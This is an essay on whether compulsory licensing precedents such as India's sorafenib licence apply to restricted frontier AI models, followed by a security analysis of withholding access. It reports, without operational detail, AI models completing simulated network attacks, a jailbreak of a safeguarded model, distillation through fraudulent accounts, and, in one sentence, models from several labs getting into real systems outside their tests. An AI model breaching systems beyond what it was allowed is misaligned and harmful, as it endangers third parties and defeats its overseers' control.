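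Indian law allows a compulsory licence if the patent owner fails to meet the public's reasonable requirements, charges more than a reasonably affordable price, or does not work the invention in India. The Bombay High Court's *Bayer Corporation vs. Union of India* (2014) reports that Natco relied on all three grounds. Bayer's own medical director estimated that 8,842 Indian patients needed the drug, and Bayer supplied about 200 of them in 2011.

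Natco had to sell a month's supply for about Rs 8,800, some 97% less than Bayer charged, and pay Bayer a 6% royalty on its sales. According to BioCentury's *India grants compulsory license for Nexavar*, Natco also had to make the drug itself and give it free to at least 600 needy patients a year. In 2013 a tribunal raised the royalty to 7%, or about Rs 616 ($12) per month's supply. The High Court upheld the licence in July 2014, more than three and a half years after Natco's first letter.

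Bayer argued that its price had to pay for research, including research on drugs that failed, and an AI developer would probably argue the same if a state tried to force it to share a model. Bayer said it spent about Rs 114 billion on research and development in 2010, but it never produced audited accounts of what sorafenib had cost. It was entitled to recover up to half of the drug's research costs from the American government, because few Americans have the cancers it treats, and it didn't disclose how much it had received. The Bombay High Court counted Bayer's failure to disclose against it. A developer that cites the cost of training should expect to be asked for its accounts.

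Bayer also pointed to a programme under which patients who bought three days' tablets got the rest of the month's supply free. The court replied that Bayer chose who qualified, on a doctor's recommendation, and had described the programme as charity. Patients can't insist on charity, so the programme didn't make the drug available to the public at an affordable price. By that standard, a developer that admits some hospitals to a trusted access programme at its own discretion hasn't made the model available to hospitals. A good reply is that Bayer used its discretion to limit discounts, whereas a developer that checks applicants may be trying to keep a dangerous tool from people who would misuse it.

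### HIV drugs for Rwanda

Canada was the first country to announce that it would use the 2003 waiver to export medicines, and its law took effect in May 2005. By then Apotex, the country's largest maker of generic drugs, had agreed to produce a tablet that combined three HIV drugs. Several companies held patents on the ingredients.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2003 | WTO members agree the waiver |
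| May 2004 | Canada passes its law |
| May 2005 | The law takes effect |
| July 2006 | Canada's health department approves the tablet |
| July 2007 | Rwanda notifies the WTO that it wants to import it |
| 4 September 2007 | Apotex applies for a compulsory licence |
| 19 September 2007 | Canada grants it |
| May 2008 | Apotex wins Rwanda's tender |
| September 2008 | The first shipment leaves |

Rwanda waited five years after the waiver for the first tablets, though the decision on the licence took only fifteen days (Government of Canada, *Report on the Statutory Review of Sections 21.01 to 21.19*, 2007). Elliott (2008) calculated in *Delivery past due* that the 15.6 million tablets the licence covered would treat more than 21,000 people for a year. Apotex charged 19.5 US cents a tablet, less than any generic price then publicly reported. The second and last shipment was due to leave in September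 2009 (IP-Watch, 2009).

People disagree about who was to blame for the delay. A defence of the Canadian system on the website of KEI, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, counts just over two months of procedure and attributes a year of the delay to the lack of any country asking for drugs. That is fair to the officials, but the procedure helps to explain why no country asked, because an importing country had to identify itself publicly before it could be sure of getting anything. Weber and Mills report that developing countries told Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, that they feared pressure from drug companies and the World Bank. These countries had seen Abbott Laboratories refuse to launch several newer drugs in Thailand after Thailand issued a compulsory licence for one of its HIV drugs, and the United States put Thailand on a list of countries whose patent protection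 it considered inadequate.

Apotex also had to ask the patent owners for voluntary licences, and had talked to them informally for about six months before Rwanda came forward. It sold the tablets at the cost of their ingredients. Afterwards it would not use the system again unless Canada simplified it.

A five-year delay would be far worse for someone who wanted a frontier model. The HIV drugs were still useful in 2008, but an AI model that led the field five years ago is of little use against today's attackers. Retaliation would also hurt more, because a developer can switch off a model that a country's hospitals are already using, while Abbott could only withhold new drugs from Thailand.

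### Patents on atomic energy

Sorafenib and HIV drugs mainly endanger the people who take them. The closest precedent for a technology that endangers others is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private companies. Congress worried that the few firms with government nuclear contracts would patent the important inventions and keep newcomers out.

The Act let the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, declare a patent "affected with the public interest" if the invention was of primary importance to producing or using nuclear material. Companies that held or had applied for a permit for nuclear work could then get a licence to use it. Without such a declaration, a company could still apply for a licence, but it had to show that the owner wouldn't license the patent on reasonable terms. The owner was entitled to a hearing and a reasonable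 royalty. The rule was temporary, and after several extensions it covered only patents applied for before September 1979. Few companies, if any, seem to have used it.

The government forced companies to share civilian nuclear technology but forbade them to share weapons technology. Congress barred patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons, let their inventors apply for a financial award instead, and kept weapon designs secret.

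This division is an attractive precedent for AI, because only firms with permission to handle nuclear material could benefit from a licence. A similar rule could entitle only approved hospitals to use a restricted model. But the Commission could license a reactor patent without spreading dangerous knowledge, since the patent was already public, and it controlled the uranium through separate permits. A model's weights contain the dangerous knowledge, and anyone with enough chips can use them, so licensing the weights freely would mean losing control of the dangerous part.

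### Whether licensing discourages invention

Owners may invest less in making inventions if they expect the state to license them. Studies of two large compulsory licensing programmes give some evidence on whether this happens.

During the First World War, the United States confiscated German-owned patents, and from 1919 it licensed many of them to American firms. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, divided nearly 130,000 American chemical patents granted between 1875 and 1939 into 7,248 narrow fields, 336 of which included at least one licensed patent. They then compared the change in the number of patents by American inventors in those 336 fields with the change in the others. Tariffs and better scientific education affected all the fields, so they can't easily explain a difference between them.

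Licensing increased American inventors' patents by about 20%. The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, presumably because firms had to learn how to make the chemicals before they could improve on them. Licences weren't assigned at random, so firms may have chosen fields where invention was about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena tested for this in several ways and concluded that the bias probably made the effect look smaller than it was. French inventors, who couldn't get the licences, showed no similar increase.

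These results concern the people who received licences. Baten, Bianchi and Moser looked at the German side and found that licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention there. That counts against the simple prediction that owners stop inventing when they lose a monopoly. But German chemists are unlikely to have expected a wartime confiscation every few years.

The other programme involved the Bell System, which included AT&T, its equipment maker Western Electric, and Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor. In 1956 Bell settled an American antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge and to stay out of other industries. The settlement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents.

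*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how often other companies' patents cited Bell's, a sign that they were building on Bell's work. It estimated that citations rose by 17% in the first five years. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those from large, old companies by only about 6%. The version published later (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) describes comparing Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other companies.

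The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications, although that was the industry the government had meant to open up. Bell's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect other companies' telephones. A rival could now copy Bell's telephones for free but had almost nobody to sell them to. Similarly, a start-up with the right to use an AI developer's inventions would gain little if it couldn't get computing power or customers.

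None of these studies shows what happens when investors expect licensing before they pay for research. In both programmes the state licensed inventions that already existed, under circumstances unlikely to recur. Bell also had an unusual reason to keep inventing, because regulators tied its profits to its investment. Its researchers built less on its own patents after 1956, though others' gains more than made up for this. A developer that must raise $2 billion for its next model in a competitive market may react more strongly than Bell did. The studies also do not cover technologies whose spread could endanger the public, and patents are a rough measure of progress.

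### Why a patent licence would deliver little

If a German court granted the hospital a compulsory licence on every patent Anthropic holds, the hospital still couldn't use Mythos. It would be allowed to build a similar model, but it wouldn't have the weights, the engineers' know-how or the chips. Patents don't usually stop anyone from building a model. Google holds an American patent on the transformer, the design behind most large language models, and other developers build transformers anyway.

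Even for chemicals, a patent often omitted part of what a manufacturer needed. Moser and Voena recount that in 1923, during a court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make the gout drug cincophen from a confiscated German patent and failed. The German company BASF omitted critical details of its process for making ammonia from its patent application, and American firms took nearly ten years to reproduce the process. Bell, by contrast, held a symposium in 1952 to teach its licensees how to make transistors, for which each company paid $25,000 as an advance on royalties. AI developers publish much less about their best models than BASF did about its process, so a licence without instruction would be even less useful.

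European lawmakers recently considered whether a compulsory licence should include such trade secrets. *Dispute over trade secrets clouds EU crisis licensing talks* (Preiss, 2025) reported that the treatment of trade secrets and know-how was the main sticking point in negotiations over a law on licensing in emergencies. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (European Union, 2025), adopted in December 2025, lets the European Commission license patents across the whole EU, but Article 2(3) provides that it "does not impose any obligation to disclose trade secrets". Companies may still agree to share their secrets.

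The Commission may grant a licence only as a last resort, after the EU has formally declared a crisis and the patent owner has had a chance to comment. The licence expires when the crisis ends. An attack on one hospital would probably not count as such a crisis, and even during a declared crisis the Commission couldn't use the regulation to obtain the weights of Mythos.

A state can't easily get around this through chips either. Article 31 of TRIPS allows compulsory licences for semiconductors only for public non-commercial use or to correct anticompetitive behaviour, which is stricter than its rule for medicines. A government couldn't license Nvidia's patents simply so that a local firm could sell cheaper chips. Making advanced chips also takes factories and know-how that a licence doesn't provide.

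### Forced transfer, forced supply and state use

A state that wanted to do for AI what India did for sorafenib could order the developer to hand over its weights. Some recipients would have the chips to run them and wouldn't depend on the developer for service. But the order couldn't meet the conditions that make compulsory licensing tolerable to owners. Natco had to stop selling tablets if its licence ended, and anybody could check whether it had. A recipient of weights could secretly keep a copy after its licence expired, remove the filters, or have the weights stolen. The state couldn't enforce limits on the order's scope or duration, and no royalty on the recipient's sales would compensate the developer for what a thief did with the model.

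The state could instead order the developer to supply the service from its own servers. The hospital would send its questions to Anthropic, which would keep its weights secret. The order could name the users, limit the quantity and end on a fixed date, and Anthropic could still suspend an account that someone misused. This is much closer to a real compulsory licence, but it makes the owner work for the applicant, whereas Bayer only had to let Natco make the drug. The developer could comply half-heartedly, with slow answers or a weakened model, so the state would need inspectors to test the service. EU crisis rules are a partial precedent, since they provide for orders that companies fill ahead of others.

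A foreign state would have trouble enforcing either order. India could license sorafenib because Natco had factories there, but Mythos runs on servers that Anthropic controls and the US government can restrict. Germany could make supply to hospitals a condition of selling AI there, but Anthropic might leave the German market, much as Abbott withheld its drugs from Thailand.

The third possibility is that the state uses the model itself and pays the owner. Under a 1910 American law, the government may use any patented invention without asking, and the owner can only sue for reasonable compensation. The law covers patents and, since a later amendment, copyright, but not trade secrets, so a government would need a new power to use Mythos without its developer's consent. Its cybersecurity agency could then examine hospitals' systems, which would give the German hospital the protection it needs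 without an account of its own. But the government could also use the model against journalists or opponents, so the law would have to confine the agency to defensive work and let an independent body inspect its records.

For a hospital that needs the model urgently, forced supply from the developer's servers is usually the best of the three options. State use would be better where there are too many users to check, or where the staff at each hospital couldn't use the model well. Forced transfer makes sense only for a model that is safe to release, and a state could ask a developer to publish such a model without a compulsory licence.

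### How much the hospital should pay

Natco's 7% royalty would be far too low for a frontier model if every customer paid on those terms. In this invented example, a model costs $2 billion to train and one training run in three fails, so each successful model has to earn $3 billion towards training for the developer to break even on all its runs. Over its life, the model will produce 150 million units of a million tokens each, at a cost of $20 per unit. At a price of $40, the developer earns $20 a unit towards training, or $3 billion in all.

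A state orders the developer to supply hospitals with 15 million of those units, a tenth of the total. The price could include a larger or smaller contribution to the cost of training.

| Contribution to training costs | Per unit | Price to hospitals | Total from hospitals | Total if every customer paid this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| A royalty of 7% of the price | $1.50 | $21.50 | $22.5 million | $225 million |
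| A share of this model's training | $13.33 | $33.33 | $200 million | $2 billion |
| A share that also covers failed runs | $20 | $40 | $300 million | $3 billion |

If every customer paid only a 7% royalty, the developer would recover less than a tenth of the $3 billion, and investors would be unlikely to fund the next model. Even the third row leaves the developer $1 billion short, because it omits the cost of the failed runs. The Bombay High Court held that Indian law counted only what an owner had spent on the licensed invention. That rule would bankrupt an inventor if every court applied it to them, even though it looks fair in a single case.

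Bayer could bear a low royalty because Indian patients were a small part of its market, and most of them would never have bought sorafenib at Bayer's price. Similarly, if the developer had planned to refuse the hospitals and has spare chips, it loses no sales by charging them $21.50. If it would otherwise have sold those units to banks at $40, the hospitals' discount costs it $277.5 million, which taxpayers should arguably cover.

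The payment could be lower if the state had already helped fund the training. If it had paid $500 million, the hospitals' share of this model's cost would fall from $13.33 a unit to $10. Under the European Union regulation, the Commission must consider public support when it sets the payment, along with how far the owner has already recovered its research costs. Canada's formula lowered the royalty for poorer countries. A similar formula for AI would let a clinic in Rwanda pay little more than the cost of producing its answers, while a German hospital paid a substantial share of the training cost.

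### A monopoly the state never granted

Even people who believe strongly in property can accept the reasoning behind the sorafenib licence.

1. Natco could make the drug, and Bayer could stop it only because India had granted Bayer a patent.
2. India grants patents for public purposes, which its patent law lists. They include encouraging inventions and making them available at affordable prices.
3. A state that grants a privilege for a purpose may limit it when the owner uses it in a way that defeats that purpose.
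4. So India could let Natco make the drug if Natco paid Bayer fairly.

Even Nozick thought that a patent should last only about as long as someone else would have taken to make the invention.

The first step fails for a frontier model. The hospital can't run Mythos without Anthropic because Anthropic keeps the weights on guarded machines, not because a state has forbidden the hospital to run it. Anthropic also hasn't made the patent bargain, since it hasn't published the weights and can't stop a rival from independently training an equally good model. If Germany abolished all its patents, patients could buy cheaper drugs, but the hospital still couldn't run Mythos without Anthropic.

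Trade secrets, like patents, get part of their value from public enforcement. If an engineer sold Anthropic's model weights to a rival, the company would expect the courts to stop the rival from using them and prosecutors to charge the engineer, since its own security does little to stop an employee who has access. In the United States, stealing a trade secret for commercial gain has been a federal crime since 1996, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. The public also gets less in return for this protection than for a patent, because the owner of a secret publishes nothing and the protection has no fixed end. If the state may set conditions on patents, it seems odd that it may not set any on trade secrets.

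The reply shows that the state may attach conditions to its help, but not that it may demand the secret. The police protect people's diaries from burglars, and that doesn't entitle the government to publish them. When India stopped protecting Bayer against Natco, Natco could start making tablets, but if Germany stopped protecting Anthropic's secrets, the hospital would gain nothing unless somebody leaked the weights. The nearest equivalent to a compulsory licence would be for courts to stop enforcing a developer's ban on distillation if a rival paid a royalty. The rival could then train on the model's answers, but this wouldn't help a hospital that wanted to use the model.

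A state that wants to compel supply therefore needs some other justification, such as the hospital's need or the danger of the product. American pesticide law provides a precedent. Manufacturers must give the government safety data before selling a pesticide, and since 1978 the government has been able to rely on one company's data when it assesses a rival's product, though the rival has to pay. Monsanto objected that its data were trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court agreed that the data were property, and held that the government might owe compensation for data submitted while the law promised confidentiality. But Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the law changed, because it applied knowing the terms.

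A parliament could treat frontier models the same way. It could announce that any developer selling a new model above a certain level of ability must also supply it to approved hospitals, at a price that includes a fair share of the training costs. If the parliament imposed this duty on an existing model, it would owe the developer compensation for the resulting losses.

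## The security case for restricting access

A parliament could oblige developers to supply approved hospitals, but somebody would have to decide which hospitals to approve, because the model is dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from most applicants in April 2026 because it feared that some of them, or thieves who got into their accounts, would use it to break into other people's computers. If that fear was justified, the safety of people who never asked for access may have to come before both the hospital's need and the nurse's contribution.

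The argument has four premises:

1. General access to a given model raises the expected harm to third parties. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up.
2. Restricting access to that model lowers this harm.
3. No milder measure would lower it nearly as much.
4. Third parties' claims to safety defeat the claim to access.

If all four premises are true, a developer or government may refuse access. Each concerns a particular model at a particular time, so a good reason for withholding Mythos Preview in April 2026 may no longer be good a year later.

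### What the restricted models can do

To break into a computer, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The research group Epoch AI looked at the two skills separately in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a margin of error from three to thirteen months, on some fifteen tests, most of which measured how well models write exploits.

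Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Companies in Project Glasswing reported far more serious flaws in April and May than in 2025, but Anthropic had given them up to $100 million in credits to search for them. In curl, a heavily checked free program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whole attacks by putting a model inside a simulated company network and seeing whether the model can take control of it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a small, undefended network in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks, the hardest of which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that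 these two OpenAI models had solved that network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the summer, never did.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing power. It also reports that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, which are both good reasons to expect the model to do worse against a real company. OpenAI's filters were also off, so the test shows little about the public version, but it is the right test for anyone deciding whether to release a model without filters.

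There is less evidence on biology, and it is older. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. That year, the research organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 44% of a set of hard questions about laboratory work with viruses, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own fields.

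Good answers from a model don't necessarily make a beginner competent in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of standard virology tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, against about 7% of the internet-only group, which is not a significant difference. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is weak evidence about those of late 2026, but it does suggest that biological danger depends on practical skill as well as on the model. Still, one successful biological attack could kill far more people than most computer break-ins, and there is no equivalent of a software update for stopping an epidemic.

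### Whether attacks have increased

A dangerous ability causes harm only if someone uses it. By 13 November 2026, the public register of software flaws had 100,222 entries for the year, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching with AI, but finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, much the same share as before.

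That is partly reassuring, because it suggests that most of the people searching want to fix what they find. But if the number of flaws doubles and the same share is exploited, twice as many flaws are exploited. The share is also a rough measure, because more organisations may now register flaws, which raises the number of entries without making anybody less safe. For that reason Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number registered.

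Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's analysts found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

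None of this shows how much harm a general release of Mythos without filters would have done. No catastrophe followed OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.5, as sceptics point out, but that version had filters, and Epoch AI found GPT-5.5 clearly weaker than Mythos at writing exploits. Epoch AI expects that wide access to abilities like those of Mythos would force companies to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Since most organisations can't speed up overnight, the first premise seems true of unfiltered models that write exploits this well, but it is much less certain for the safeguarded version.

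### Whether keeping a model back keeps people safe

The NCSC found that the attackers were using cheap published models or accounts from illegal resellers, and that they exploited only old weaknesses. A critic of restriction could argue that criminals are already succeeding without Mythos. A defender could reply that they still rely on old weaknesses because they don't have a better model. The evidence fits both explanations, but it does show that withholding the strongest model can't stop the attacks people are already making.

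Restricting access also does nothing to prevent a developer's own accidents. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems outside their security tests in the summer of 2026, without any customer being involved.

Published models are the most serious difficulty for the security case. The Stimson Center, an American foreign policy think tank, cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that they are six to nine months behind the frontier. If so, a published model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. The center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) concludes that restriction works only in the immediate short term, but accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

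The second premise may be true until a comparable model is public, but after that it is false, because withholding the old model no longer reduces harm by much. The lag therefore limits how long a developer can justify withholding any one model. But by the time a published model matches Mythos Preview, GPT-6.2 Astra will be well ahead of it. A series of temporary restrictions can therefore keep a hospital permanently nine months behind, though the criminals who attack it will usually be behind as well.

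The delay is most valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026, Infosecurity Magazine) reports that Glasswing's searches had turned up 37,966 suspected flaws by 2 November. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of them to the software's maintainers, who had fixed another 217, or about 0.6% of the total. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that fixes rose by only 15 in the eight weeks to 2 November, while nearly 12,000 new findings arrived. At that rate the maintainers would need about fifty years to deal with the reports they already have.

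These figures make the project look worse than it is. They cover only flaws in open-source software that Anthropic itself reports. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that fixes that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco make to their own products don't appear in Anthropic's ledger. The ledger seems to lag even for open-source software. VulnCheck has traced 442 registered flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Attackers had exploited two of them.

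Still, the delay is producing fewer repairs than hoped because people have to check each finding. Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, examined 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 described no real vulnerability. If the flaws remain when a comparable model is published, the restriction will have only postponed many of the attacks.

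### Defenders who are left out

Excluded defenders have a stronger complaint than people who just want the newest product, because refusing them can also harm third parties. If criminals lock the German hospital's records, its patients suffer. A fair calculation of expected harm has to include the attacks that wider access would prevent.

This could make the first premise false. If access would help defenders more than attackers, general release would lower the expected harm to third parties. Anthropic's partners did benefit from access. Anthropic reported in May that a bank in Glasswing had used Mythos Preview to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, and that Palo Alto Networks had issued a release with more than five times its usual number of fixes.

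But wider access to the model doesn't add people to do the repairs. If a thousand more researchers pointed Mythos at curl, Stenberg would have a longer queue of bug reports. The hospital has a better case for access, since its own staff would repair the flaws it found in its own systems.

Attackers can also use new tools sooner. Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in September that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers. A criminal whose AI agent crashes a hospital's server may not care, but the hospital has to be sure that its own agent won't switch off a ventilator. Attackers learn from security fixes too. Greig describes a flaw that an AI agent used for defence had found in BeyondTrust software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week. A hospital that installs updates once a month would have been exposed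 whether or not it had Mythos.

In cybersecurity, the benefit to defenders probably doesn't outweigh the danger of giving everyone an unfiltered model immediately. It does justify giving the model to defenders whom the developer can vet. The case for restriction also weakens as defenders get better at fixing vulnerabilities.

### Milder measures

In May Anthropic said it was not releasing Mythos-class models because, as eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* summarises it, safeguards had not kept up with capabilities. If so, the third premise was true at the time. Anthropic released Fable in June, and a jailbreak was reported within three days. The filters also blocked too much. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might go to the weaker model.

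Neither problem kept Fable off the market for long. Anthropic has sold it worldwide since July, so it can hardly claim that refusing all access is necessary. The third premise is now false for the safeguarded version, unless someone finds a new way around the filters and the developer can't block it quickly.

Filters don't help a defender who needs to write an exploit to check that a flaw is real. For these users, vetting is a milder measure than refusing access, as in Anthropic's three tiers. If a developer can check an applicant, the possibility that somebody else would misuse the model is a poor reason to refuse that applicant. But vetting has to depend on the danger an applicant poses, and a ban on all foreign nationals does this badly because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a German one.

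Some measures help people who have no access to the models. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free scans by its strongest models on request, and maintainers don't need a Mythos account to receive the findings.

The Stimson Center recommends resilience instead of restriction, meaning faster patching and sturdier systems. It objects that restriction distracts from this work, and reports that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from America's main civilian cyber defence agency for 2027. That is a strong objection to the budget but a weak one to vetting, which costs the agency almost nothing. Better patching also takes years, and access can be restricted in the meantime.

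### Secrecy and concentrated power

The Stimson Center also argues that openness improves safety because many people examining a model can find faults that one company's staff would miss. This is true, and it is a reason to disclose tests and failures, but it doesn't show that everybody needs the weights. AISI tested the Astra models with their filters off, and OpenAI didn't have to publish the weights. Giving independent testers access avoids much of the harm of secrecy while keeping the restriction in place.

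The worry that restriction gives companies and governments too much power is harder to answer. According to the Stimson Center, the government's tighter control of AI followed a public clash over the military use of Claude, so measures against risk could also serve to discipline a company that had displeased officials. Countries that depend on American models have learned that Washington can cut them off. If restriction puts third parties at the mercy of a company or a government, they lose some security of a different kind.

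Whoever controls a model can also endanger third parties. This doesn't affect the evidence that the model can break into networks, or that withholding it delays attackers. But it makes the fourth premise harder to establish, because the danger from the model has to outweigh both the danger from its controller and the applicant's claim. The model's danger probably does outweigh them when a restriction lasts a few months and admits anyone who passes a public test, but this is doubtful for a permanent power to choose who may use advanced AI.

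### Theft and distillation

Two further reasons for restricting access don't depend on a customer's intentions. A thief can steal a model from an honest customer, and a customer can copy a model's abilities without asking a dangerous question.

The risk of theft grows with the number of organisations that hold a model's weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 2% chance of having them stolen in a given year. With fifty independent holders, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. One theft is enough to defeat the restrictions, since the thief can remove the filters and pass on copies. Giving the weights of Mythos to a German ministry may therefore be unwise even if the ministry is perfectly trustworthy. A stolen account is much less serious, because the developer can close it.

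Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can pass on the original model's abilities without its filters. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If a developer published a model trained on such exchanges, anyone could use the skills it had learned.

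This reason applies even to the safeguarded version, but it doesn't justify refusing ordinary customers. A developer can limit the volume of answers, look for fake accounts and block questions that seem designed for training, and it should tell people when it does so. The Stimson Center recounts that Fable at first sent suspected distillation requests to a weaker model without telling the user. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after launch.

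Developers also have a commercial motive for blocking distillation. If a spin-off trained a cheap model on Claude's translations of medical records, the model would learn nothing from them about breaking into computers. A developer that blocks this is protecting itself from competition and shouldn't call it a security measure.

### Comparing three policies

The evidence doesn't settle how much harm each policy would cause, but an invented example can show which facts matter. Assume that a developer has a new model that is good at writing exploits, and can choose among three policies for the next year:

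- Under open release, anyone may use the model without filters. The developer keeps the weights.
- Under safeguarded release, everyone gets the version with filters, and approved defenders get the less restricted one.
- Under approved users only, nobody else gets the model in any version.

Suppose attackers would use an openly released model to do an expected $1 billion of extra harm to third parties. Filters and vetting would stop 90% of this under safeguarded release, and admitting only approved users would stop 98%. Defenders would also use the model to prevent harm.

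| Policy | Extra harm by attackers | Harm that defenders prevent | Net change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | $1,000m | $600m | +$400m |
| Safeguarded release | $100m | $400m | −$300m |
| Approved users only | $20m | $300m | −$280m |

Safeguarded release does slightly better, because the filtered version gives some help to small defenders whom the developer hasn't approved. The table below gives the net change in harm under four other assumptions.

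| Policy | Filters and vetting miss 20% | Defenders gain nothing | A published equal exists, and both sides use it | A published equal exists, but mostly attackers use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | +$400m | +$1,000m | +$40m | −$200m |
| Safeguarded release | −$200m | +$100m | −$30m | −$190m |
| Approved users only | −$280m | +$20m | −$28m | −$148m |

In the first column, the safeguards let through 20% of the harm instead of 10%, which makes admitting only approved users the best policy. The ranking changes when they let through 12%. A developer that wants to offer a safeguarded version therefore needs to know quite precisely how well its filters work.

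The second column fits biology better than cybersecurity, because defenders can't quickly turn knowledge of a new pathogen into protection. Every policy in that column adds to the harm, and admitting only approved users adds the least. If the model has no other use, even that policy is worse than not offering the model at all.

The third column assumes that someone has published a comparable model and that both attackers and defenders use it. The developer's decision then matters a tenth as much to either side, but the policies rank the same as in the original case. So the publication of a comparable model doesn't by itself make open release the safest policy. But because the differences between policies are now small, a claim to access that $700 million of extra harm would have outweighed may well outweigh $70 million.

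In the last column, attackers have switched to the published model, so open release of the developer's model adds only $100 million to the harm they do. Many defenders haven't switched, perhaps because hospitals can't run a model themselves and would rather buy a service. Defenders therefore still prevent half as much harm as before, and open release becomes the best policy by a small margin. This result depends most on who takes up the published model first. The slowness of defenders, which Chismon warns about, counts against open release early on, when attackers would be first to use the developer's model, but it can count in favour once attackers already have the published one.

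A small chance of disaster can outweigh all this. If open release carried a 1% chance of an attack that cost $100 billion, that alone would add $1 billion to the expected harm. Nobody can confidently estimate such a small chance of something that has never happened, so two careful people could use the same table and reach different conclusions.

The figures also omit the benefit to ordinary users. When the safeguards miss 20% of the harm, restricting the model to approved users prevents $80 million more harm than safeguarded release does. If the safeguarded version had 200 million users, that would be 40 cents each, and most of them would get more than 40 cents' worth of use from it in a year. The people who are harmed aren't always the people who benefit, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter. But societies let people drive, knowing that some drivers will kill strangers, so not every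 risk to third parties is enough to defeat a claim.

### A claim that is absent and a claim that is outweighed

If the danger is great enough to justify refusing someone access, it could do so in two ways. Either the person never had a claim to something so dangerous, or they had one and other people's safety outweighed it. The refusal is right in both cases, but the refuser still owes the person something only in the second.

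The American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a locked cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. Most people think he may do this but should pay for the furniture afterwards. It is hard to explain why he should pay unless the owner still had a claim to the furniture during the storm, since the hiker would owe no one for burning driftwood.

Some philosophers think that rights have their exceptions built in. On their view, the cabin's owner never had a right against desperate hikers. She had only a right that nobody burn her furniture without an emergency, and a separate right to payment if someone burned it in one. This view gives the same answer about the cabin. But the obvious explanation for her right to payment is that the hiker burned something of hers that he would normally have had to leave alone.

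Other dangerous things give a more varied picture than either view suggests.

In the United States, anyone who buys dynamite needs a federal licence or permit. A quarry has a serious reason to want one because it blasts rock. If officials refuse because thieves emptied its store last month, they owe the quarry an explanation, and a new decision once it has fixed the locks. Someone who wants dynamite to entertain party guests has no comparable reason, and officials owe them nothing more than a refusal.

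Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold live smallpox virus. A collector has no claim to a vial, however careful he is. A vaccine researcher in Brazil has a better reason to want the virus, but she has no claim to keep it in her own laboratory either, because one accident could kill millions. She may still have a claim to benefit from research on it, for example by having one of the two laboratories run a worthwhile experiment for her or share its results.

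A patient in severe pain has a strong claim to morphine. Requiring her to see a doctor first protects her and protects others, because some of the morphine would otherwise reach people addicted to it. The rule is reasonable only if she can see a doctor. A state that requires a prescription and then lets her wait three weeks for an appointment has wronged her, even if the rule itself is right.

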